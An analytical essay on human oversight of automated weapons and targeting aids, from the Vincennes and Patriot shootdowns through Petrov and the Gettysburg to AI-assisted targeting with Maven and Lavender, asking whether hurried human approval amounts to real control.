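In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the criteria made the software's label especially important. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that crews of Patriot, a ground-based American missile system, had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. A crew therefore had no reason to fire at a track labelled as an aircraft, but could fire at the same track if the software labelled it a missile.

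### Approval and veto

Some systems act only when an operator approves, which human factors researchers call management by consent. Others act unless the operator stops them, which they call management by exception. An operator who does nothing has therefore rejected the system's proposal under management by consent, but relied on it under management by exception.

| | Ten seconds to decide | Five minutes to decide |
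|---|---|---|
| **System fires only if he approves** | He can check one or two things. If he is still undecided, the system holds fire and an enemy missile may hit. | He can query the contact again, call another unit and send warnings. If an interruption distracts him, the system holds fire. |
| **System fires unless he vetoes** | He can look for one obvious reason to stop it. If he is still undecided, the system fires. | He can make the same checks, but must keep track of the countdown. If an interruption distracts him, the system fires. |

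Suppose a system proposes 100 engagements, and an operator with ten seconds for each fails to decide on 30 per cent of them but gets the rest right. Under an approval rule, the system fires only if he agrees, while under a veto rule it fires unless he objects. If 90 of the contacts are enemy missiles and ten are friendly aircraft, 27 missiles get through under the approval rule, and three friendly aircraft are shot down under the veto rule. If the numbers are reversed, three missiles get through under the approval rule, and 27 friendly aircraft are shot down under the veto rule. With five minutes for each engagement, he might leave only 2 per cent undecided, and either rule would then cause fewer than two mistakes in 100.

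When a commander chooses between the two rules, he decides in advance whether to use the automation in every case where the operator runs out of time. He has to guess what mix of contacts the crew will face, and that mix can change within hours.

An operator's ability to use a veto also depends on how alert he is. Course slides on Patriot published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) compare its operators to air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators. Patriot operators must track aircraft they cannot direct while waiting for a rare event that demands a quick and precise response. An operator who has watched friendly aircraft for hours may not be ready to use a veto within ten seconds.

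### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers, displays and missiles, detected the airliner by radar 47 nautical miles away. Investigators later compared the system's recordings with what crew members had reported or remembered.

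| | What the system recorded | What some of the crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| **Identification signal** | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | A momentary Mode II, code 1100 |
| **Altitude at missile launch** | About 12,950 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| **Speed at missile launch** | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| **Route** | Inside the airway, about three miles from its centreline | Turning into an attack position |

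Only military aircraft use Mode II, while both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters used Mode II with code 1100. One operator saw that code on a separate identification indicator and announced an F-14. Another labelled the aircraft an F-14 on the ship's large display.

The indicator had probably picked up a different aircraft. It queried aircraft within a certain range, which did not move with the track the operator had selected. He left the range set on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

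The crew had other reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the American holiday weekend. The airliner was 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable the crew consulted. Its pilot did not answer repeated radio warnings, probably because he was busy with air traffic control and was not listening to the distress frequency. One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him but was also directing the fight with the gunboats.

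About seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire. Rogers had known about the aircraft for less than four of those minutes, and General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that he effectively had less than a minute to decide. Rogers fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

In roughly the last half-minute before that decision, an operator reported that the aircraft was descending. Investigators suggested that, under stress, he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. He may also have misread his screen, or colleagues may have mistaken the ranges he called out for altitudes. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

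### Did Aegis correctly identify the airliner?

A common account is that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew ignored it. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, written when parts of the report leaked in 1988, gave an early version in which sailors misread accurate radar data. That part matches the investigation's findings, and Fogarty even thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

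Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify an aircraft's type. A crew member first entered the contact as "unknown, assumed enemy", and another later tagged it as an F-14. The aircraft's Mode III signal was consistent with an airliner but did not prove it was one, since Iranian military aircraft also used that mode and sometimes followed commercial routes. The aircraft was climbing, which was strong evidence against an attack dive. But the large display in front of the senior officers could not show altitude, so they had to look at a smaller readout.

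The investigation accepts that a separate indicator received a Mode II signal, although the main tracking system never held one for this aircraft. Snopes, a fact-checking site, therefore overstates the case when it says that no console showed one.

Failing to check the altitude was disuse, because the officer advising Rogers on air defence had the correct figure on his console and passed on the spoken reports instead. A glance would have taken a second or two, during which the airliner would have come about 0.2 miles closer. This judgment doesn't depend on hindsight, because a report of a diving fighter was important enough to justify so quick a check. Dzindolet and colleagues had predicted in 2001 that disuse would be the main danger in combat, but they expected operators to replace the aid with their own effort, whereas this officer relied on colleagues he knew and thought reliable.

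Treating the Mode II signal as proof of an F-14 was closer to misuse. An operator who understood the indicator would have moved its range and queried the aircraft again before identifying it. Fogarty recommended teaching operators the indicator's strengths and weaknesses and studying whether it could follow the selected track automatically. These recommendations suggest that other operators might have made the same mistake, and that it may not have been obvious at the time.

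Aegis had made no recommendation, so Rogers's decision to fire was neither misuse nor disuse of one. It is uncertain how much the disuse of the altitude data contributed to his decision. Crist thought that the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft nine miles away could still attack from 13,000 feet and Rogers had other reasons to suspect the aircraft. If Crowe was right, Rogers would have fired even without the officer's error.

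### Trusting a track and doubting its label

When the air-defence officer asked to engage at 20 miles, Rogers already had his superior's agreement to fire at that range if the aircraft did not turn away. Rogers held off because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions that might be expected from an F-14. For more than a minute, he relied on Aegis for the aircraft's position and course while doubting the F-14 label his crew had given it. Some of his subordinates accepted that label and overlooked the altitude measurement attached to the same track.

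The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Two of its crew recalled seeing a Mode III code and judging the aircraft to be what sailors called a "Haj" flight. The captain of the *Sides* judged the aircraft no threat to his ship, partly because it would not pass close by and partly because it had emitted no military radar signals. He was under less pressure than Rogers, since his ship was not under attack and the aircraft was not heading for it. The tactical officer on the *Sides* could not remember hearing the "Haj" report, so the crew's better guess may never have reached him.

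An Aegis track combines information from different sources. The radar measures position, the aircraft transmits its identification code, and a person may have typed the label. Crews could learn to ask where each item came from before using one to confirm another. Several men on the *Vincennes* believed the aircraft was an F-14, but much of their agreement went back to a single reading they had all heard over the ship's voice circuits. A questionnaire asking crews how much they trusted Aegis would not have revealed this.

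### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. An identification query brought no reply, and the Patriot crew believed they were under attack. According to the British inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

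On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The software had classified the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile, and the battery engaged it as one. The Defense Science Board's public summary gives no decision time and cautions that investigators often lacked the data to determine exact causes.

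Both sequences began with a misclassification. The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. Criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have excluded more friendly aircraft, but might have missed a weapon that nobody expected Iraq to have.

The identification signals that should have prevented such mistakes were missing. The British report, as The Register quotes it, linked the Tornado's loss to a failure of the aircraft's own identification equipment. More broadly, the Defense Science Board said that Mode IV, the encrypted military signal, had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

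The probabilities of these two faults multiply. As an invented example, suppose the software mislabels one friendly flight in 2,000 as a missile, and one friendly aircraft in ten fails to reply. Then one flight in 20,000 will look like a missile and give no reply. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the 30-day war, so crews could expect about two such cases. If only one aircraft in 100 failed to reply, they could expect one in every five wars of that size.

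Training made crews less likely to question the label. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had weakened. The Defense Science Board reported that operators learned to trust the software. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

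The rules also gave the crew little time to question the system. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the inquiry found that crews were taught to engage early. It thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. Waiting would have served as a check, but a dangerous one if the missile had been real. Even a fully sceptical crew would have had little information to check the classification against and few people to ask. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery.

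Patriot's rate of friendly fire depends on whether the losses are divided by engagements or by sorties. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft and nine ballistic missiles engaged. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. A designer could call the rate per sortie excellent, but a crew about to fire should care more about the share of engagements that were friendly fire.

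The Army's use of Patriot was misuse when judged by its expected result. Planners knew that the sky would be full of friendly aircraft and that Mode IV often failed. They could therefore have foreseen that when Patriot labelled a target as a missile and received no friendly reply, the label needed further checking. Saying the same of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado relies more on hindsight. They did not know how few missiles Iraq would fire, their instructors had taught them to trust the system, and a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them while they waited. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 faced a similar problem, but their commanders had ten days after the first loss to act on it.

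### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet centre that monitored early-warning satellites. He had to judge whether a warning was real rather than whether to fire a weapon. The account of that night rests largely on interviews he gave many years later, so it is less reliable than the accounts of the American cases.

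The system reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, and then four more. Petrov suspected a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but the Soviet leadership would have needed much of that time, so he had only minutes to decide. He reported a malfunction, and no missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust.

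His reasoning can be put in numbers, though these are invented. Suppose that the chance of an American attack that night was one in 1,000, and that one attack in 100 would begin with only five missiles. Suppose also that the system produces a false alarm of this kind on one night in 1,000. The chance that the warning was real would then be:

(0.001 × 0.01) ÷ (0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.001) = about 1 per cent

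If nine in ten attacks began with five missiles, the same warning would have been correct about 47 per cent of the time. Petrov's estimate of how the Americans would attack therefore mattered as much as his view of how reliable the satellites were.

On the first set of numbers, rejecting the warning was neither misuse nor disuse, because the aid was the worse guide. The fact that no missiles came does not prove this. Petrov later said he had never been certain, and if small opening strikes had been plausible, the same choice could have been disuse even with no missiles coming. It helped that his decision was partly reversible, since ground radar would soon have detected real missiles, whereas reporting the warning as genuine might have started a retaliation that nobody could recall.

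Petrov's case is weak evidence that a human in the loop will stop a bad warning. He had minutes to reason, the warning contained an oddity he could recognise, and he had independent sensors to compare it with. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw what looked like a single missile, which is how an attack on a radar might look, and their identification query appeared to confirm it.

### The Gettysburg and its own strike group's jets

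The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was responsible for air defence for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier group in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement was attacking ships with drones and missiles. Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, after American strikes on Yemen and a Houthi counter-attack, two F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the *Gettysburg*'s system showed the jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew then mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The identification equipment and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, should have marked the jets as friendly, but both were unreliable. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage while its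 helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that both identification sources were working. A new watch had just taken over and did not know about the fault in the identification equipment, according to The Washington Times (2025). If the contact had been a subsonic cruise missile first seen 20 miles away, the crew would have had about two minutes to stop it.

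The *Gettysburg* fired at both jets within about a minute. The first jet was lost, but its crew ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. Someone called over the radio to stop shooting, but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The system's first error might have lasted seconds, but the people who could have corrected it took much longer to realise they were firing at their own aircraft.

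Broken identification equipment has the same effect as jamming, because operators can no longer use a missing friendly reply to judge whether an aircraft is friendly. The display may look the same as when the equipment works.

Relying on the "unknown" label was misuse, and that judgement depends less on hindsight than it does for the Tornado's loss. The faults were frequent and known to people on board. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* repeats one account that the identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. Investigators found that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he could have understood and reduced the problems beforehand. However, for a newly arrived operator whom nobody had told about the fault, trusting the display was reasonable given the poor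 information available. The misuse came more from how the ship's watch was managed than from that operator's view of the machine.

Poor teamwork removed some of the chances to catch the error. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, weak cohesion across the group and a lack on the cruiser of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for colleagues speaking up firmly when something looks wrong. On the *Vincennes*, one officer did speak up, but the operator reporting a descent was even more forceful. Crews need to voice doubts, but they also need a quick way to settle which of two conflicting reports is right.

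### What changed after 2003

The Patriot losses led the commanding general of the Army's air and missile defence centre to ask the Army Research Laboratory to study human performance, alongside the official inquiry. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for decades. Hawley (2017) argues in *Patriot Wars* that automation does not reduce the need for expert operators, because supervising an automatic system is itself a demanding job. Crews who only rehearse set drills may know which button to press but be unable to tell when the system has gone wrong.

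The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, and changes to Patriot's software, displays and training to make that possible. It also called for repairs to Mode IV, better sharing of the air picture and safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor is a simple way to identify aircraft in advance, because an aircraft in the right place at the right time is probably friendly. It works only if pilots can reach it and every battery knows where it is, and an enemy who learned the route could use it too.

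The Army was also reportedly speeding up Blue Force Tracking, a system that shows where friendly forces are. The armed forces have since introduced Mode 5 to succeed Mode IV. Even with better signals, operators still need a working display. One of the faults that watchstanders on the *Gettysburg* described was a failure to show Mode 5 replies.

Little public evidence shows whether the reforms made Patriot crews better at rejecting wrong labels. The Army tested upgraded Patriot software with soldiers at White Sands Missile Range between May 2012 and January 2013, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. A test can show whether crews handle the situations its planners include, but it would reveal a one-in-20,000 error only if the planners deliberately created the conditions for it.

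Even a long run without losses would be weak evidence that the reforms had worked. If the true rate stayed at two friendly aircraft lost per 41,000 sorties, another war of that size would still have a 14 per cent chance of passing without a loss. If the reforms halved the rate, the chance would be about 37 per cent, which is less than three times as high.

Exercises can provide better evidence by repeating the situations that lead to rare errors. Trainers could present a crew with a mix of real threats and friendly aircraft that have dead transponders and descend like missiles, then count both wrong shots and missed missiles. Fogarty made a similar proposal in 1988, to fly some target drones on airliner profiles during live missile exercises. Each crew would need enough trials with friendly aircraft and with threats, because a crew could avoid all wrong shots by never firing.

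The Navy responded to the *Gettysburg* shootdown by spending over $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies and beginning 15 training initiatives, officers told The War Zone. They said the identification fault affected other ships as well. These figures do not show whether a tired watch team would now notice a missing reply or pass the fault on to its relief.

### The risk of slowing the system down

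More manual control can weaken defence against missiles, a risk that is easy to overlook when looking only at the friendly-fire cases. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight engagements succeeded and one probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board thought a largely automatic design would be necessary against heavy missile attacks, even though it was poorly suited to the 2003 war.

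Suppose that an operator must engage ten missiles within 60 seconds and takes eight seconds to approve each shot. He can approve seven, and three missiles get through. A veto rule would allow all ten shots. If he approved everything at once to save time, he would in effect restore automatic fire, while his superiors believed that a person was checking each target.

Commanders can try to get the benefits of both automatic fire and human approval by allowing automatic fire only at tracks that move in ways no aircraft could, and requiring approval for the rest. This depends on the software classifying tracks correctly. The F/A-18 pilot died after Patriot's software classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile, the category where the case for automatic fire is strongest. A second requirement, such as confirmation from another radar, would reduce that risk, but it would delay the response, or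 block it if the link failed.

Commanders can also change the mode as the threat changes, normally requiring approval to fire but allowing automatic fire during a mass attack. The Defense Science Board expected future crews to face missiles and aircraft at the same time, which is when this choice is hardest. On the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the Houthi response came sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend the group. If they had switched to faster firing then, they would have done so with more friendly jets in the air than planned. Before switching, a commander needs to know which friendly aircraft are still flying and whether the equipment that identifies them is working.

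## AI-assisted targeting: reviewing machine proposals at speed

Air-defence crews have only minutes to decide because a missile may already be on its way. Staff who plan strikes on ground targets can usually choose when to attack, so their deadlines come from commanders, moving targets and the number of proposals waiting for review. A decision-support system can shorten the work on each proposal, but it can also generate more proposals than the same staff can check.

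American forces used such a system, the Maven Smart System, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The software company Palantir builds Maven, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon project started in 2017 to search drone video for objects automatically. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and estimates roughly 80,000 since then. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary.

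### From sensor to strike

Maven first puts data from many sources on one map. In 2024, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Before Maven, analysts moved between separate systems and sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places.

Computer-vision models then look for objects in satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. A person confirms or rejects the label. Large language models let analysts ask questions about the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. For a chosen target, Maven ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike it by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike on the same screen and watch the result.

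People have several chances to stop a proposal before that. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries an investigation by Bloomberg, lists analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews among those who traditionally take part. In simplified form, their work looks like this:

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What he can do | What he may not see |
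|---|---|---|---|
| **Data fusion** | Records from many sources on one map | Query or correct a record | A contradicting note in an unconnected database |
| **Detection** | A labelled box on an image | Accept or reject the label | Why the model chose it |
| **Ranking** | A shortlist with priorities | Reorder it, drop a target, ask for newer intelligence | Candidates the software left out |
| **Vetting** | The intelligence behind the target | Confirm it or send it back | Changes since the last image |
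| **Legal and collateral checks** | The site's recorded use and the expected harm nearby | Object, or suggest another weapon or time | A civilian use that nobody recorded |
| **Approval** | A summary and weapon options | Approve, delay or refuse | Which earlier checks were hurried or skipped |

Each reviewer receives the previous reviewer's conclusion as part of the evidence. A commander may therefore think that five people have confirmed a target when all five relied on the same record. Similarly, several men on the *Vincennes* believed they were tracking an F-14 because of one reading.

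Commanders receive both dynamic and deliberate targets. A dynamic target, such as a moving missile launcher, may go from detection to strike in minutes, so the label on the image matters a great deal. A deliberate target, such as a headquarters, may have been on a list for years, and the main danger is that the list is out of date.

### How long a reviewer has

Project Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to Katrina Manson, a journalist and author of a 2026 book on the project, as cited in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). The CSIS guide says the claim of a fivefold increase in targeting speed came from Manson's interview with an anonymous official at the agency that produced Maven's computer-vision models. No independent test supports the figure, and the Pentagon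 and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran (Al-Monitor, 2026).

The military describes a more limited role for the software. RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said AI tools can turn work that took hours or days into seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls a CENTCOM spokesperson telling her that the tools help generate "points of interest". She adds that the language models were speeding up the steps around finding targets in images, not finding the targets themselves.

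The time available for each proposal is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of proposals. Suppose 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift, for a total of 240 hours, or 864,000 seconds, a day. These staffing figures are invented because the real ones are not public.

| Proposals to review in a day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| **5,000 (reported capacity with language models)** | 173 seconds |
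| **1,000 (reported capacity without them)** | 14 minutes |
| **400 (about the number struck daily after three weeks)** | 36 minutes |

The last row uses a CSIS estimate, reported by Al-Monitor, that American forces were by then hitting 300 to 500 targets a day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That averages about 342 a day, or 7 per cent of the reported capacity.

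Capacity is the number of candidates the system could process, not the number anyone reviewed or attacked. Some candidates will be duplicates, some will fail a check, and some will not be worth attacking. The military has not published how many proposals its staff examined, so outsiders cannot calculate how long they spent on each, and it would be wrong to say that American reviewers had 173 seconds per target in Iran.

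At 1,000 strikes in a day, the average gap between strikes is roughly 86 seconds. That figure describes the campaign's tempo well, but an essay in War on the Rocks concludes that it was also the time left for each targeting decision. This would be true only if one team made all the decisions in turn and started that day. Many teams can work in parallel, and staff had chosen many of the first day's targets in advance.

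Reviewers can also spend more time on some proposals than on others. If the 20 reviewers gave all 5,000 proposals a 30-second look and discarded 4,000, they would have almost 12 minutes for each of the remaining 1,000. This protects civilians as long as nobody treats a proposal as confirmed because it passed the first look.

Queries quickly reduce the time available for other proposals. If a query takes 20 minutes and reviewers raise one on 2 per cent of the 5,000 proposals, the rest get 152 seconds each instead of 173. If they query 10 per cent, the rest get 59 seconds. A conscientious reviewer therefore leaves his colleagues less time for their proposals, and a supervisor who watches only the queue will blame him for the delay.

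### Accept, accept, accept

Manson describes an army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first but later changed his mind. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little indication of why the software had flagged them.

His behaviour might have been misuse, but the anecdote isn't enough to show that it was. He may have learned from experience that the system was nearly always right. He may also have been accepting detections for a map, while someone else decided whether to attack. In that case, a problem could arise later if the next officer sees that a human validated the label but doesn't know that the validation took one click.

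The habit does more harm when the labels are less accurate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. The models have probably changed since, so these figures are weak evidence of Maven's accuracy in 2026.

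These figures can still illustrate what a reviewer contributes. Suppose that 60 of 100 labels are right and that a reviewer correctly judges 84 per cent of both the right and the wrong labels. He will accept about 50 right labels and 6 wrong ones, so 11 per cent of the labels he passes on are wrong. If he accepts half the labels without looking and reviews the rest, that share rises to 30 per cent. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time, the same reviewer would reject 15 right labels to catch 4 wrong ones. As with the officer who refused targets he could not confirm, that can still be the better choice if a wrong label could lead to an attack on civilians.

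Organisations can push reviewers to accept proposals without ordering them to. In late February 2026, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets, and American forces hit more than 1,000 in 24 hours. A commander who has promised that many targets will notice the same evening if one is missing, but may not learn for weeks, if ever, that one was wrong. A reviewer who understands this has a reason to approve doubtful proposals even if he doesn't particularly trust the software, so training on automation bias would not change much.

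### Lavender and the errors commanders accept

The sharpest dispute about rapid review concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they had often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army had approved wide use of the system after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time.

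The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of the law and the military's directives. The two accounts differ on facts that outsiders cannot check, especially what analysts did in practice. The military could have required independent examination, and officers under pressure could still have ignored the rule.

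If the officers' account is right, a shortage of staff does not fully explain the speed. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 staff hours, less than a day's work for the 20 hypothetical reviewers. Ten minutes per name would have taken them 26 days, which is long in a war but not impossible, especially if they had started with the people due to be attacked soonest. A longer look at the same evidence might not have helped. Checking that a target is male can reveal that the system has marked a woman by mistake, but not that it has confused a man with a militant. At a 10 per cent error rate, the system could have wrongly marked 3,700 people.

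Later reporting put more weight on what commanders had permitted. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers strike a much wider range of militants and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each attack. Earlier reports had described similar allowances for junior militants. An officer who knows that his superiors accept that one name in ten will be wrong, and that up to 20 civilians may die in each attack, can approve a bad proposal without overestimating the machine's accuracy. The responsibility then lies mostly with whoever set the limits, and an experiment on automation bias would not detect the effect of those limits.

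### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and some counts are higher.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. An independent inquiry gave its findings to CENTCOM in April, according to an official cited in a report carried by Egypt Independent. The official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years. In October, officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is known about the inquiry therefore comes from officials speaking anonymously.

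Satellite images support part of their account of the faulty intelligence. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial images indicate that walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by 2017, and one from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a tool that was not connected to the database staff use to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its classification.

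The *New York Times* reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, which would be even older. The officials may have had a less detailed picture, or one that covered a different part of the compound, so the age of the imagery alone may not explain the mistake.

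Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that this contributed directly to the Minab school strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, that the failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. A White House spokeswoman responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

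AI's role is much less clear. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes former military leaders who say the compound would have been a deliberate target on a list built up over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. Bloomberg's sources say staff fed the site into Maven along with other candidates, and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Both accounts can be true, since people may have put the site on the list years earlier and software may have helped choose it from that list. Nobody has shown publicly whether Maven's ranking moved the site up, whether a language model handled its file, or what the final reviewers had on their screens.

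### Bad data and deference

Suppose a reviewer opened the file, read that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard, saw an old image that did not contradict this, and approved the strike. His mistake would have come from the record, without any persuasion by an algorithm, and he could have made the same one with a paper folder.

If the reviewer approved the site because Maven had ranked it highly, he was deferring to the software. Whether he did so depends on what he would have done with the same record, image and amount of time but no recommendation. Reviewers who would still have approved the site need better data, while those who would have looked further need a reason to keep looking after they see a recommendation.

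Bloomberg's sources said that some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it was unclear why. If those staff skipped a check because no warning appeared, they made an omission error. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, which suggests that Maven previously had a weak alarm of this kind or none.

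If targeting software can't detect outdated records, the absence of a warning is no evidence that a record is current. Suppose, for illustration, that one record in 200 is dangerously out of date, so a list of 1,000 targets contains five such records. If the software never flags them, a record without a warning still has a one in 200 chance of being out of date. If it flags 90 per cent of them and raises no false alarms, that chance falls to about one in 2,000. A new function that flags outdated records could therefore help a great deal, but as with other reliable aids, reviewers might then look less carefully for the errors it missed.

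Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people judge. According to officials, Maven cut the time staff spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Some of that time had gone to drudgery, but it also gave people a chance to notice details that might call a target into question, such as a football pitch at a site listed as a barracks.

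The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff most likely to ask about civilians. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team went from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the Minab site. These reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it's uncertain whether one would have led to a warning. Target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is also optional under US doctrine. It's still unknown whether anyone vetted this target.

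American forces made similar mistakes before Maven was in wide use. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and the 2021 drone strike there that killed ten civilians. That history is evidence against AI being the main cause, but AI could still have contributed, because an institution that already makes such errors can make more of them when it picks targets faster. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, blamed the command more than the technology and said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence.

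### Does approval show control?

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that having a person approve every strike may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Defenders of AI-assisted targeting often cite this approval in response to concerns, but a person who lacks the time, evidence or authority to refuse a proposal can approve it without influencing what happens.

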